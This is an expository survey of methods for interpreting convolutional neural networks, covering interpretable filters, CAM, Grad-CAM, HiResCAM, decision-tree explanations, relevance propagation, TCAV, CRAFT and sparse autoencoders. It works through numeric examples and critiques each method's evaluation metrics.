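Few filters in an ordinary CNN correspond to a part of the object, so Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the training to make each filter in a high layer respond to one part of one kind of animal. Their method needs the same class labels as any classifier, but no outlines of parts. They claim that "people can directly identify object parts (filters) that are used for decisions", but their experiments mostly test whether the filters detect parts, not whether the decisions use them.

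### A template for every position

The method works on one filter's feature map at a time, a grid of n × n activations after the ReLU. A filter that has found a part should produce a single compact peak, but the part may lie anywhere in the photograph. The researchers therefore drew up n² templates, one for each position the peak could have. The template for position μ is also an n × n grid, with the values

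t_ij = τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1),

where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from cell (i, j) to μ, β controls how quickly the values fall with distance, and τ is a small positive constant. The value is τ at μ itself, drops with each step and levels off at −τ. One more template, the negative template, has −τ in every cell and represents an image without the part. To measure how well a map fits a template, the program multiplies each activation by the template value in the same cell and adds up the products.

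The paper sets β to 4. On a 3 × 3 map, the template for a peak in the centre has the value 1 in the centre, −1/3 in the four cells beside it and −1 in the four corners, all in units of τ. A map with an activation of 6 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has a fit of 6. If a second activation of 6 appears in a corner, the fit falls to 6 − 6 = 0, the same as for a blank map. The template for that corner also gives a fit of 0, because the centre is two steps from the corner and has the value −1. A second activation of 6 right beside the centre would lower the fit by only 2, so the templates penalise a separate peak further away more than spread around a single peak. With the negative template, the blank map has the best possible fit, 0, and the map with one peak has a fit of −6.

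### From fit to loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures classification errors. Zhang and colleagues add a second loss for each filter:

Loss_f = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)].

This is minus the mutual information between the filter's maps x and the templates T, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. p(x|T) is the exponential of the fit between x and T, divided by the sum of the same exponential over all the maps the filter produces. p(T) is the probability of a template before anyone has seen the image. With the paper's settings, this is the same for every template, including the negative one, and equals 1/10 on a 3 × 3 map.

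The loss can also be written as a constant plus two entropies, which measure uncertainty. The first is the uncertainty about whether a map matches a position template or the negative template. It is low when the filter clearly activates on some images and not on the others. The second is the uncertainty about which position template the map matches, and it is low when the map has one peak. Reducing the first entropy should make a filter respond to only one class, and reducing the second should make it respond to only one place in each image.

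The program uses the class labels when it calculates how to change the weights. It assigns each filter to the class whose images activate that filter most on average. For an image of that class, the target is the template centred on the filter's strongest activation. For any other image, the target is the negative template. A filter assigned to cats should therefore learn to produce one strong peak on each cat and nothing on dogs.

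Neither entropy depends on whether the peak marks the same part in different photographs. A filter that peaked on the head of one cat and the paw of the next could meet both entropy requirements. Zhang and colleagues assume that shapes repeated across an object are more likely to be textures or edges, while a pattern that occurs only once is more likely to be a part. They expect a left eye and a right eye to get separate filters, because the surroundings of the two eyes are mirror images. The experiments had to test whether filters trained this way stay on one part.

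The method also adds a mask layer to the network. For each image, this layer finds the strongest activation in a map, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and sets negative results to zero. In the 3 × 3 example, this removes everything except the centre, including the second peak. On a 14 × 14 map, the mask keeps activations within three steps of the peak, a diamond of 25 cells out of 196, and weakens them more the farther they are from the peak. Later layers receive only the masked map. The mask layer never uses the negative template, so even in an image without the part, it still passes on the strongest activation and those around it.

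### How much clearer the filters became

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three VGG networks (VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16). In each, they applied the method to the top convolutional layer and to a new layer they added above it. They took the lower layers from networks already trained on ImageNet, then trained the modified and ordinary networks further, using the same photographs for both. They left out residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip over layers, because those connections usually mix patterns from different filters in one map.

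The photographs showed 37 categories of animal and came from three collections with marked parts. One has boxes around the heads and legs of 30 kinds of animal. Another marks the centres of 15 parts in about 11,800 photographs of birds. The third, Pascal VOC Part, outlines the parts of six animals. Most of the networks learned to tell a single category from all other images, and the rest to distinguish the six or the 30 animals from one another.

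The first of the paper's two measures, part interpretability, adapts the overlap score from Network Dissection. A filter matches a part in an image if the IoU is above 0.2. The filter's score for each part is the share of images containing that part in which it matches, and its overall score is the highest of these.

The second measure, location instability, does not use outlines. If a filter always marks the shoulder, the distance from its peak to the head should hardly change from one photograph to the next. The researchers divided this distance by the diagonal of the image and took its standard deviation across photographs. They averaged the result over several landmarks, such as the head, neck and torso, and over all filters. Lower values are better. The table gives both measures for networks trained on one animal from Pascal VOC Part.

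| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, modified | Location instability, ordinary | Location instability, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.096 |

An average filter in the modified VGG-16 matched its best part in 77% of the photographs that showed the part, up from about half. Part interpretability fell only for VGG-S trained on sheep, from 0.287 to 0.251. For VGG-16 trained on all six animals together, part interpretability rose from 0.723 to 0.897.

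Both measures are lenient. Part interpretability counts only the part a filter matches most often, so a filter that matches the head in 80% of images and the torso in 70% scores 0.8, the same as if it never matched the torso. The parts are also broad; a bird's torso, for example, includes its neck and wings. Location instability uses only the 100 photographs with the strongest activations for each landmark, and a filter's strongest responses can look much more consistent than the rest. But the ordinary filters were scored the same way, and the gaps between the two kinds of filter are large.

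A filter can also be clear even if the part it detects has no common name. In an expanded version of the study, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), Zhang and colleagues write that most of their filters may describe regions such as the head and neck together, or the place where the torso meets the tail. They still labelled the filters by hand. In the cat network, 55.8% of the filters were labelled "eye" and 32.7% "nose and mouth". In the bird network, the most common labels were "torso" (36.5%), "neck" (21.2%) and "head" (19.2%).

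### The effect on accuracy

The modified networks were less accurate in single-category tasks. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.58% to 96.67% on the collection of 30 animals and from 98.66% to 95.39% on Pascal VOC Part, so its error rate more than doubled on the first and more than tripled on the second. AlexNet lost much less accuracy, and on birds it fell only from 95.59% to 95.35%.

By contrast, the modified networks were more accurate on tasks with several categories. VGG-16's accuracy at telling the six animals apart rose from 89.71% to 91.60%, and VGG-M's rose from 81.93% to 88.03%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with clear meanings early in training make later training easier. But the modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, so the accuracy comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from the clearer filters or the added layer.

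### What the mask does and what the loss does

The researchers computed both measures on maps that had already passed through the mask layer, which is reasonable because the later layers receive the masked maps. But the mask deletes everything except the area around one peak, so it will make almost any filter look more like a part detector, whether or not training changed what the filter responds to.

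The expanded version makes it possible to check this, because it includes networks with the mask layer but without the filter loss. For the top layer of VGG-16 on Pascal VOC Part, location instability was:

- 0.139 in the ordinary network
- 0.125 with an extra ordinary layer
- 0.094 with the mask alone
- 0.096 with the mask and the filter loss

Results were similar for the other three architectures, where the mask alone and the full method differed by at most 0.002. So by this measure, the filter loss, which is the main part of the proposal, added almost nothing in the top layer. The mask can't move a filter's own peak, so it probably works through the layer below, whose masked maps leave the top layer only a few small patches to respond to.

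The loss did reduce location instability in the lower of the two modified layers. The mask alone lowered it from 0.139 to 0.134, and adding the loss lowered it to 0.126. On the collection of 30 animals, the figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. Zhang and colleagues also measured, before masking, how much of the filters' activation fell inside the area the mask would keep. In VGG-16, this share was 37.0% without the loss and 56.6% with it. Training with the loss therefore concentrated the filters' responses, but 43% of the activation still fell outside that area, as did 59% in VGG-S.

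The loss also made filters more specific to one class. In a VGG-16 trained on the six animals, the average peak activation was 948.9 on a filter's own class and 81.5 on the others. Without the loss, the two figures were 40.5 and 12.9. The ratio rose from about 3 to about 12, although the filters still activated on other animals.

There is no mask-only control for part interpretability, so the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 combines the effects of the loss, the mask and the extra layer.

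### From clear filters to reasons

Part interpretability and location instability can't show whether the CNN's decisions depend on the filters, because both metrics are computed only from the feature maps. Replacing all the weights above those maps with random numbers would not change either metric.

The filter loss can produce a clean detector for cats' ears even if the later layers give its output almost no weight. A filter's existence is therefore weaker evidence that it helps with classification than it would be in an ordinary network, where only classification errors shape the filters.

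Zhang and colleagues tested whether individual filters carry useful information. They took the highest activation in a single filter's map and called the image a bird if it exceeded a threshold. This rule was right 82.4% of the time in the modified VGG-16 and 72.1% in the ordinary one, averaged over all filters in the top layer. They used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, which inflates both figures. The result shows that a filter's output would be a good basis for recognising birds. It doesn't show whether the network's own classifier relies on that output, and neither version of the study tests this by switching off filters.

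The expanded version includes pictures of how much each part contributed to a prediction. The researchers obtained those contributions with a separate explanation method because clear filters alone were not enough to determine them.

An advantage of the mask is that it blocks all of a modified filter's activations outside a small area around the peak. With an ordinary filter, the feature map may peak on the head while later layers use weak activations elsewhere in the map. However, receptive fields in a high layer are so large that a peak on the head can still depend on what surrounds the head. Later layers also receive the position and height of the peak, and either could carry information that the label "head" leaves out.

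A filter that detects a single object part is easier to describe, but its contribution to the CNN's decision has to be calculated separately. Suppose a researcher calculates that a filter added 4 points to the cat score. This helps explain the decision only if the researcher can also describe the pattern the filter detects, which is easy for a filter that responds to heads and hard for one that responds to wheels, legs and paws. Members of the same group later built a decision tree on their filters to calculate the contributions.

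Any explanation obtained this way describes the modified network, not the ordinary one, which has different filters and makes different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also found that slightly smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the modified networks, and they attribute this to the loss of texture information.

### One object and no shared parts

The method assumes that each image contains a single object. In a photograph of two cats, the mask would remove one of the two heads. The expanded version lists this as a limitation and adds that the method is unsuitable for textures. If a network would naturally recognise a leopard by its spots, the method pushes it to rely on other features.

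Tying each filter to one class causes a different problem. The top layer of the modified VGG-16 has 512 filters, about 85 for each of six animals. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there would be about one filter for every two classes. Cats and dogs also can't share a filter for ears, even if sharing one would work better for the classifier. In the first paper, Zhang and colleagues left filters for shared parts and for textures to future work, and the expanded version still had neither. It also left out residual networks, for the same reason as the first paper.

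### Groups of filters for parts and regions

In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues, including Zhang, removed some of these restrictions. They point out that the earlier filters can represent only parts in "ball-like areas", as one would expect from templates that fall off evenly around a point. Their method uses no templates. It divides a layer's filters into groups, for example five for one kind of animal, and trains filters in the same group to have similar feature maps and filters in different groups to have different ones. It measures similarity by the correlation between two filters' maps over all training images, and revises the groups after each pass through the data. A group can come to represent an irregular shape or background such as sky.

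Their measure of consistency is stricter about filters that respond to a mixture of parts. It is the entropy of the shares of a filter's region that fall on each part and on the background. A filter whose region always lies on the head scores 0, and one that spreads over several parts scores higher. By this measure, ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than feature maps shuffled at random between images. The new filters were more consistent than both ordinary filters and those of the 2017 method when their regions covered the same share of the image.

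The paper also reports the missing test on networks with skip connections. The table shows accuracy on Pascal VOC Part. In DenseNet-121, each layer also receives the output of earlier layers.

| Network and task | Ordinary | 2017 method | Groups of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one animal | 98.66% | 95.39% | 97.12% |
| ResNet-18, one animal | 97.77% | 93.30% | 96.90% |
| DenseNet-121, one animal | 98.29% | 96.55% | 97.52% |
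| VGG-16, six animals | 89.71% | 91.60% | 87.51% |

The 2017 method works on a residual network but lowers accuracy by more than four percentage points. Using groups of filters reduced accuracy less in single-category tasks, but for VGG-16 the gain on six animals became a loss. These results suggest that clearer filters don't improve accuracy in general. Shen and colleagues also measured only where filters fire, so their results don't show whether clearer filters reveal the reasons for a CNN's decision.

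### Filters for whole classes

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020), Liang, Ouyang and colleagues trained filters to respond to whole classes instead of object parts. They used a table of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that link each filter to each class. During part of the training, the program multiplies each filter's map by that filter's gate for the image's true class, so the network must classify the image mainly from the filters linked to that class. A penalty keeps most gates small. Classes can share a filter, unlike in the method of Zhang and colleagues. After training, the network runs without gates. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a residual network trained this way was 91.92% accurate, compared with 91.69% for ordinary training.

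Liang and colleagues then removed filters, which does test what the classifier uses. The gated network could no longer recognise planes without the filters linked to "plane", but an ordinary network still could after losing its plane filters. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers chose the filters differently in each network. They removed filters with a gate above 0.5 for planes from the gated network, and the 10% with the highest average activation on planes from the ordinary one. Some of that 10% may fire strongly on everything. The gated network's result is still evidence that the filters removed from it are necessary for recognising planes, since that result doesn't depend on the comparison.

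Saying that an image shows a plane because the plane filters fired explains very little, though, because it leaves open why those filters fired. Filters for the parts of a single class have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a filter that fires on cats' heads but not on dogs' heads has already done much of the classifying. Shen and colleagues make a related objection, that class-specific filters can't represent finer patterns such as parts.

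*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) learns the probability that each filter belongs to each class. It samples a group of filters for the image's class and trains the network to classify the image from that group alone. When Guo and colleagues chose the group by the true label, the loss on this task quickly fell to zero because the choice of filters revealed the label. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same problem in text classifiers, where the selection of words could encode the decision. Guo and colleagues avoided it by choosing the group according to a class sampled from the network's own predicted probabilities.

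To test whether the network uses the selected class's filters, they also measured its accuracy with only those filters and with all filters except those. High accuracy with only those filters would mean that the group is close to sufficient, and low accuracy without them would mean that it is close to necessary. Neither result would show whether the filters for "plane" respond to the wings, the tail or the sky behind them.

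## Calculating how much each filter adds to a decision

Once researchers have named what the filters detect, they can calculate how much each one added to a class score. The calculation is simplest when only one linear layer follows the filters. Suppose a network has three filters, which detect heads, legs and grass, and their average activations on one photograph are 3, 2 and 4. The weights for the class "cat" are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and the constant term, or bias, is −1. Each filter's contribution is its activation times its weight: 3 for heads, 1 for legs and 6 for grass. The contributions add up to 10, and adding the bias gives a class score, or logit, of 9.

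The grass added twice as much as the head, so "This is a cat because of the head" would be a poor explanation. The figures are exact, so setting the grass filter's output to zero would lower the logit by 6, whatever the other filters did.

A filter can supply much of a score without affecting which class wins, as the corner pixel did in the digit classifier. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, with the same bias. The filters then contribute 0.6, 1 and 6 to the dog logit, which comes to 6.6. Cat leads dog by 2.4 points, and all of this lead comes from the head filter. The grass filter supplies most of the cat score, but it adds the same 6 points to both logits and so does not affect the choice between cat and dog.

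The figures also use zero as the baseline for each filter's output. If the head filter averaged about 3 on every photograph, with or without a cat, its 3 points would not distinguish this photograph from any other. Its contribution would be close to 0 if the baseline were the filter's usual output instead. Most of the methods below explain a single logit and use a baseline of zero.

### From filters to places in the image

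Each average activation is a mean over all positions in a feature map, so the same logit can also be split by position. In this example, each map has 2 × 2 positions. The head map has 12 in the upper left, the leg map has 8 in the lower left, and the grass map has 4 in the upper right, 4 in the lower left and 8 in the lower right. All other activations are 0, so the averages are 3, 2 and 4 as before. Multiplying each activation by its filter's weight and dividing by 4, the number of positions, gives this table.

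| Filter | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leg | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 |

The last column gives the contribution of each filter, and the bottom row is a heatmap. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced this kind of heatmap under the name class activation mapping (CAM). If f_k(x, y) is the activation of filter k at position (x, y) and w_k is its weight for the class, the score is

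S = Σ_k w_k Σ_x,y f_k(x, y) = Σ_x,y Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y).

Swapping the order of the sums doesn't change the total, so the heatmap values Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y) add up exactly to the score. Zhou and colleagues use sums instead of averages and set the bias to zero, because the bias had little or no effect on accuracy. The program then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph.

The heatmap adds up the filters' contributions at each position, so it doesn't show how much each filter contributed. The 2.5 in the lower left, for example, combines 1 point from the leg filter and 1.5 from the grass filter. The positions are also less precise than they look, because filters in a high layer have large receptive fields.

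CAM needs a network that averages its feature maps just before a single linear layer. AlexNet and VGG have several fully connected layers after their feature maps, in which every output has its own weight for every input. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers and retrained the networks, so the explanation is exact for the altered network rather than the original. The error rate on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's error rate to 44.9%.

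The CAM paper tested its maps by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with the object's true position. This measures how well CAM finds objects, not whether it is faithful. The argument for its faithfulness is algebraic.

### Grad-CAM and the cost of averaging

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks with more complicated upper layers, without retraining them. When no single weight links a filter to a class, they use the gradient of the class score y. For filter k, they average the gradient over the Z positions of its feature map A^k:

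α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i,j ∂y/∂A^k_ij.

Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its α_k, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. On a network built for CAM, this gives the same heatmap as CAM, apart from the scale and the missing negative values. For other networks, the paper describes α_k as a "partial linearization" of the layers above the filter.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that averaging the gradients can produce a wrong map even when only one linear layer follows, if that layer has a separate weight for each position. Suppose a head filter has a 2×2 map with activations of 4 in the upper left and lower right. The layer's weights are 3 in the upper left, −1 in the lower right, and 0 elsewhere. The true contributions of the two activations are 12 and −4. But the average gradient is 0.5,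 so Grad-CAM assigns 2 to both positions and highlights the lower right even though it lowered the score.

Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies every activation by its own gradient before adding up the filters. They prove that the result is exact at the last convolutional layer of any CNN that ends in one fully connected layer. In one of their examples, a network predicted "potted plant". The Grad-CAM map was tidier and more plausible, suggesting that the network had used only the plant, but it was less faithful than the HiResCAM map, which showed that other parts of the photograph had also raised the score.

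When several layers with ReLUs follow the filters, gradient times activation is only a local approximation. For example, if the score is max(0, head + leg − 4) and the head and leg activations are 3 and 2, the score is 1 and both gradients are 1. The contributions are therefore 3 and 2, with a constant of −4. Lowering the head activation by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, but setting it to zero lowers the score by only 1 rather than 3, because the ReLU stops the score from falling below zero.

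| Layers above the filters | Gradient times activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, then one linear layer | Exact | Same map, without negative values |
| One linear layer with a weight for each position | Exact | Can highlight places that lowered the score |
| Several layers with ReLUs | Reliable only for small changes | Same limit, plus the averaging error |

Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and measuring how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap was 0.254, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This is weak agreement, though better than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. It is unclear from this test whether the heatmap or the patch measurement is at fault, because a photograph with a covered patch is an unusual input.

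In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for people to notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as a sign of robustness. The heatmap could accurately explain the boxer logit, since a class's probability can collapse when another class's logit rises. But someone who saw only the heatmap, which the program rescales to a standard range, would not learn that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

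Selvaraju and colleagues got a more useful result from a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. Its heatmaps concentrated on faces and hair. The researchers suspected that the network was using gender, and found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy on more balanced test images rose from 82% to 90%. This is better evidence than the heatmaps alone, because the researchers made a change based on the explanation and it had the expected effect. But the heatmaps only highlighted parts of the image, and the researchers had to supply the idea that gender was involved.

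### A tree of reasons

In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) split the score among the filters, and then among parts of the animal. They used AlexNet and three VGG networks with the filter loss from their earlier work, and trained each network to tell one kind of animal from random images.

The paper writes the score for one image as a weighted sum of the top-layer activations, with the gradients as weights, as in the lipstick study. It treats the gradients as the reason, or "rationale", for that prediction, and each product of a gradient and an activation as a contribution. It multiplies each filter's average gradient by its total activation to get one number per filter, and justifies this by the single peak in each map. But Grad-CAM averages in the same way, and a single peak doesn't change the fact that the average includes gradients at positions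 where the filter's activation was zero.

A separate list of contributions for every image would be too long to read, so the researchers merge images with similar lists into a tree:

1. Each training image of the animal starts as a leaf, with its own gradients.
2. The program merges two groups of images. It finds gradients that point in nearly the same direction as those of all the images in the new group, then keeps only the filters it needs to reproduce their scores approximately.
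3. It chooses the merge that best preserves the tree's ability to separate the animal from other images, with a bonus for having fewer groups.
4. It stops when no further merge improves this balance.

Each group is a "decision mode", a typical way the network uses its filters. For instance, one mode might rely on head filters for standing birds and another on wing filters for flying ones. For VGG-16, the trees averaged between four and five modes just below the root. To explain a new image, the program works down the tree and at each step picks the mode whose weights are most similar in direction to the image's gradients.

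The researchers also named each filter after one part so that they could add up the contributions of, for example, all the head filters. For the collection of 30 animals, they chose the names by looking at the filters. For the other two collections, they used the marked part nearest to the regions that activated the filter. On birds, the only choices were breast, forehead, nape and tail. Because they must assign every filter to a part, if the grass filter in the three-filter example were closest to the legs, the legs would get 7 of the 10 points and the explanation would not mention grass.

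### How well the tree matches the network

The table shows the results for VGG-16 on the six animals of Pascal VOC Part. The network itself was 95.4% accurate. Fitness measures how well a mode's contributions match those calculated for the individual image. Each filter scores the smaller of its two contributions divided by the larger, or 0 if the mode omits the filter or gives it the wrong sign.

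| Level of the tree | Average number of nodes | Fitness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3.8 | 0.22 | 94.2% |
| 5th | 25.7 | 0.30 | 91.0% |
| 10th | 59.0 | 0.36 | 90.1% |
| 50th | 219.5 | 0.53 | 89.8% |
| 100th | 361.5 | 0.67 | 89.4% |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 88.2% |

Across all three collections, VGG-16 had a fitness of 0.21 to 0.23 at the second level, the level short enough to read. The other networks scored between 0.33 and 0.47 there. Some of the shortfall is deliberate, because the modes leave out minor filters. Even so, one of the four or five modes gives a reader a poor estimate of what each filter contributed to the decision about a particular image.

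The fitness at the leaves is 1.00 by definition. The reference is the image's own gradient times activation, and a leaf stores the same gradients, so the calculation is being compared with itself. The fitness would be 1.00 even if gradient times activation were a bad account of the network.

The error in the part contributions is a more independent check. For the bird network, Zhang and colleagues removed the activations of all filters assigned to a part and measured how far the score fell. They subtracted this fall from the contribution calculated with the tree, averaged the differences over the images and divided by the average score. At the tree's second level, the error was 0.028 for the breast, 0.013 for the nape, 0.005 for the tail and 0.004 for the forehead, an average of 0.013. At the hundredth level, the average was 0.009.

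The formula averages signed differences, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the tree assigned the breast 2 points too many on one bird and 2 too few on the next, the error would be 0. The small errors therefore show that the tree has little overall bias towards or against a part, but it could still be wrong about individual birds. The errors are also fractions of the whole score, so an error of 1.3% hardly matters for a part that supplies half the score but would be serious for one that supplies 2%.

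Replacing VGG-16 with the tree also lowers accuracy, by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points at the second level, depending on the collection, and by 7.2 to 11.2 points at the leaves. The leaves are the most detailed level but classify worst, which the researchers attribute to building the tree only from images of the target animal. With VGG-M, the second level was slightly more accurate than the network (95.7% against 94.2% on Pascal VOC Part). This doesn't count in the tree's favour, because a faithful tree would reproduce the network's mistakes.

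Zhang and colleagues write that the tree "just provides an approximate explanation for CNN predictions". They say this is because the filter loss can only roughly tie each filter to a part, so a filter may fire wrongly on difficult images, and because each mode leaves out filters treated as insignificant. The averaged gradients and the layers above the filters also introduce error.

Other rule-based explanations do not calculate contributions. In *POEM*, Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2022) label filters with Network Dissection and look for rules such as "if bed then bedroom". A bed counts as a reason if the photograph contains one, the bed filter fires strongly, and the bed covers at least half of the area where it fires. For a network that tells bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms apart, the bed rule applied to 19% of the images, and the network predicted "bedroom" for 99% of those. Dadvar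 and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is probably looking at the bed. But a bed filter would meet all three conditions even if its weight for "bedroom" were zero, because beds and bedrooms occur together. The rule therefore shows only that the filter and the prediction are associated, and calculating the filter's contribution would require the weights.

### What made the filter fire

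Crediting 3 points of the score to a head filter doesn't explain why that filter fired. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method, traces the score back through the network one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share of the score, called its "relevance", among the units in the layer below in proportion to how much they added to its activation. If lower filters for fur and pointed ears added 4 and 2 to the head filter's activation, the fur filter gets 2 of the 3 points and the ear filter gets 1. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a heatmap.

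The usual heatmap combines the relevance of all the filters. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) presents *concept relevance propagation*, which keeps only the relevance that passes through a chosen filter. The method can therefore show where in the image the head filter's 3 points came from and which lower filters contributed to them.

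In the paper's example, a VGG-16 network classified a photograph as a bee-eater, a kind of bird. One high-layer filter seemed to respond to animals on branches. The paper notes that different paths through the network could activate the same filter. For this photograph, the filter's relevance came mainly from lower-layer filters for feathers, threads or fur, and from others for horizontal structures. The horizontal structures suggest that the branch contributed to the decision as well as the bird.

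The method divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. This is a convention, and it gives awkward results when contributions have opposite signs. If three lower filters add 5, 1 and −4, their total is 2, and sharing 3 points in proportion gives them 7.5, 1.5 and −6. Variants of the method treat such cases differently and so produce different answers. Draelos and Carin note that one common variant is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient. Tracing relevance through more layers gives more detail, but the result is still a local approximation.

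### Replacing filters with concept directions

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) uses weighted combinations of filters instead of single filters. A user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer from those of other images. The classifier's weights give the concept's direction, v. For each image in a class, TCAV then calculates how fast the class score would rise if the activations moved along v. This is the directional derivative g · v, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. The concept's TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive.

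In the three-filter example, the gradient is (1, 0.5, 1.5). If the direction for "cat's body" is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the derivative is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The derivative is the same for every image because the last layer is linear, so the TCAV score at that layer can only be 0 or 1. The score also depends only on the derivative's sign, so a concept that would raise the cat logit very slightly in every image scores 1, the same as one that would raise it a great deal.

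TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as stripes. The derivative can be positive even for an image without stripes, which means that adding stripes would raise the score. This is useful for learning what a network associates with a class, but it doesn't show how much the concept contributed to this image's score.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, object that TCAV needs a labelled set of images for each concept, so it can find only the concepts that someone thought to test. They add that gradients in large networks are noisy, and more so in layers far from the output. Their own method finds concept directions without labels. It takes the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, cuts them into crops and records the activations of each crop in a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries,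 such that

A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a crop. The researchers name each concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For the class "chain saw", they found concepts that seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Another network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow. An ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the trousers without suggesting why the network associated them with a shovel.

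Dividing activations in this way assumes that they are sums of a few concepts in positive amounts. There is also generally more than one way to divide them. For example, the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) could be mixtures of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or each could be a concept of its own. The two divisions give different lists of reasons, even though the classifier's weights are the same.

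### Measuring the importance of a concept

To measure each concept's importance, CRAFT many times multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It then estimates each concept's total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the output that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were held fixed.

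A concept's Sobol index can differ from its share of the score. If three concepts contribute 3, 1 and 6 points to a linear score, their shares of the score before the bias are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The variation each one causes is proportional to the square of its contribution, or 9, 1 and 36, so the indices are about 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that lowers the score can have a high index. But the index does capture interactions between concepts. In the earlier example of a cat score that equals the larger of the head and tail activations, both have nonzero indices, because the head affects the score whenever the random numbers make the tail activation small.

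Fel and colleagues tested the ranking by removing concepts from the activations in order of importance, and by adding them back in the same order. Over more than 100,000 images, the logit changed faster when they ordered the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. This supports the Sobol ranking, but the test may favour it, because the index is also calculated by scaling concepts down and measuring how the output changes. Ju and colleagues found that erasure tests on text favour whichever method resembles the test.

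CRAFT also tests whether the explanations help people predict a network's output on new images. On photographs of huskies and wolves, where the network had a bias for people to discover, those who saw CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those who saw none, compared with 1.34 times for Grad-CAM. On fossil leaves, CRAFT was slightly ahead of the best heatmaps, at 1.15 against 1.13. On two kinds of fox, it scored 0.87, so people did worse with the explanations than without them. Naming what a network detects can help people more than showing where, but the benefit depends on the task.

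Sparse autoencoders are another way to find concept directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations x into a list of features z, usually many more than the layer has filters. It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises many features being active at once, on the assumption that features which are rarely active together are easier to name.

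If one linear layer follows, a feature's contribution is its activation times the effect of its direction on the logit. Suppose the filter activations are again 3, 2 and 4, and the only active feature has an activation of 3 and the direction (1, 0.5, 1). It rebuilds the filter activations as 3, 1.5 and 3. With the cat weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, it contributes 8.25 of the 10 points. The other 1.75 points come from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, which no feature explains. An explanation that omits this remainder is incomplete even in the linear case. If more layers follow, the contributions of features are local approximations, like those of filters.

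### Concept directions in a deepfake detector

In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) applied concept directions to Xception, a CNN trained to tell real faces from deepfakes (faces altered by software). They found 16 concepts in one of its high layers using FaceForensics++, the image collection it was trained on.

The method learns two directions for each concept. The encoding direction is how the activations shift as the concept increases, and the decoding direction is used to measure how much of the concept is present. The two differ when concepts overlap. Suppose concept A shifts two activations by (1, 0) and concept B shifts them by (1, 1). Both raise the first activation, so that activation alone can't distinguish A from B. The decoding direction (1, −1) gives 1 for A and 0 for B, so it measures A without being affected by B.

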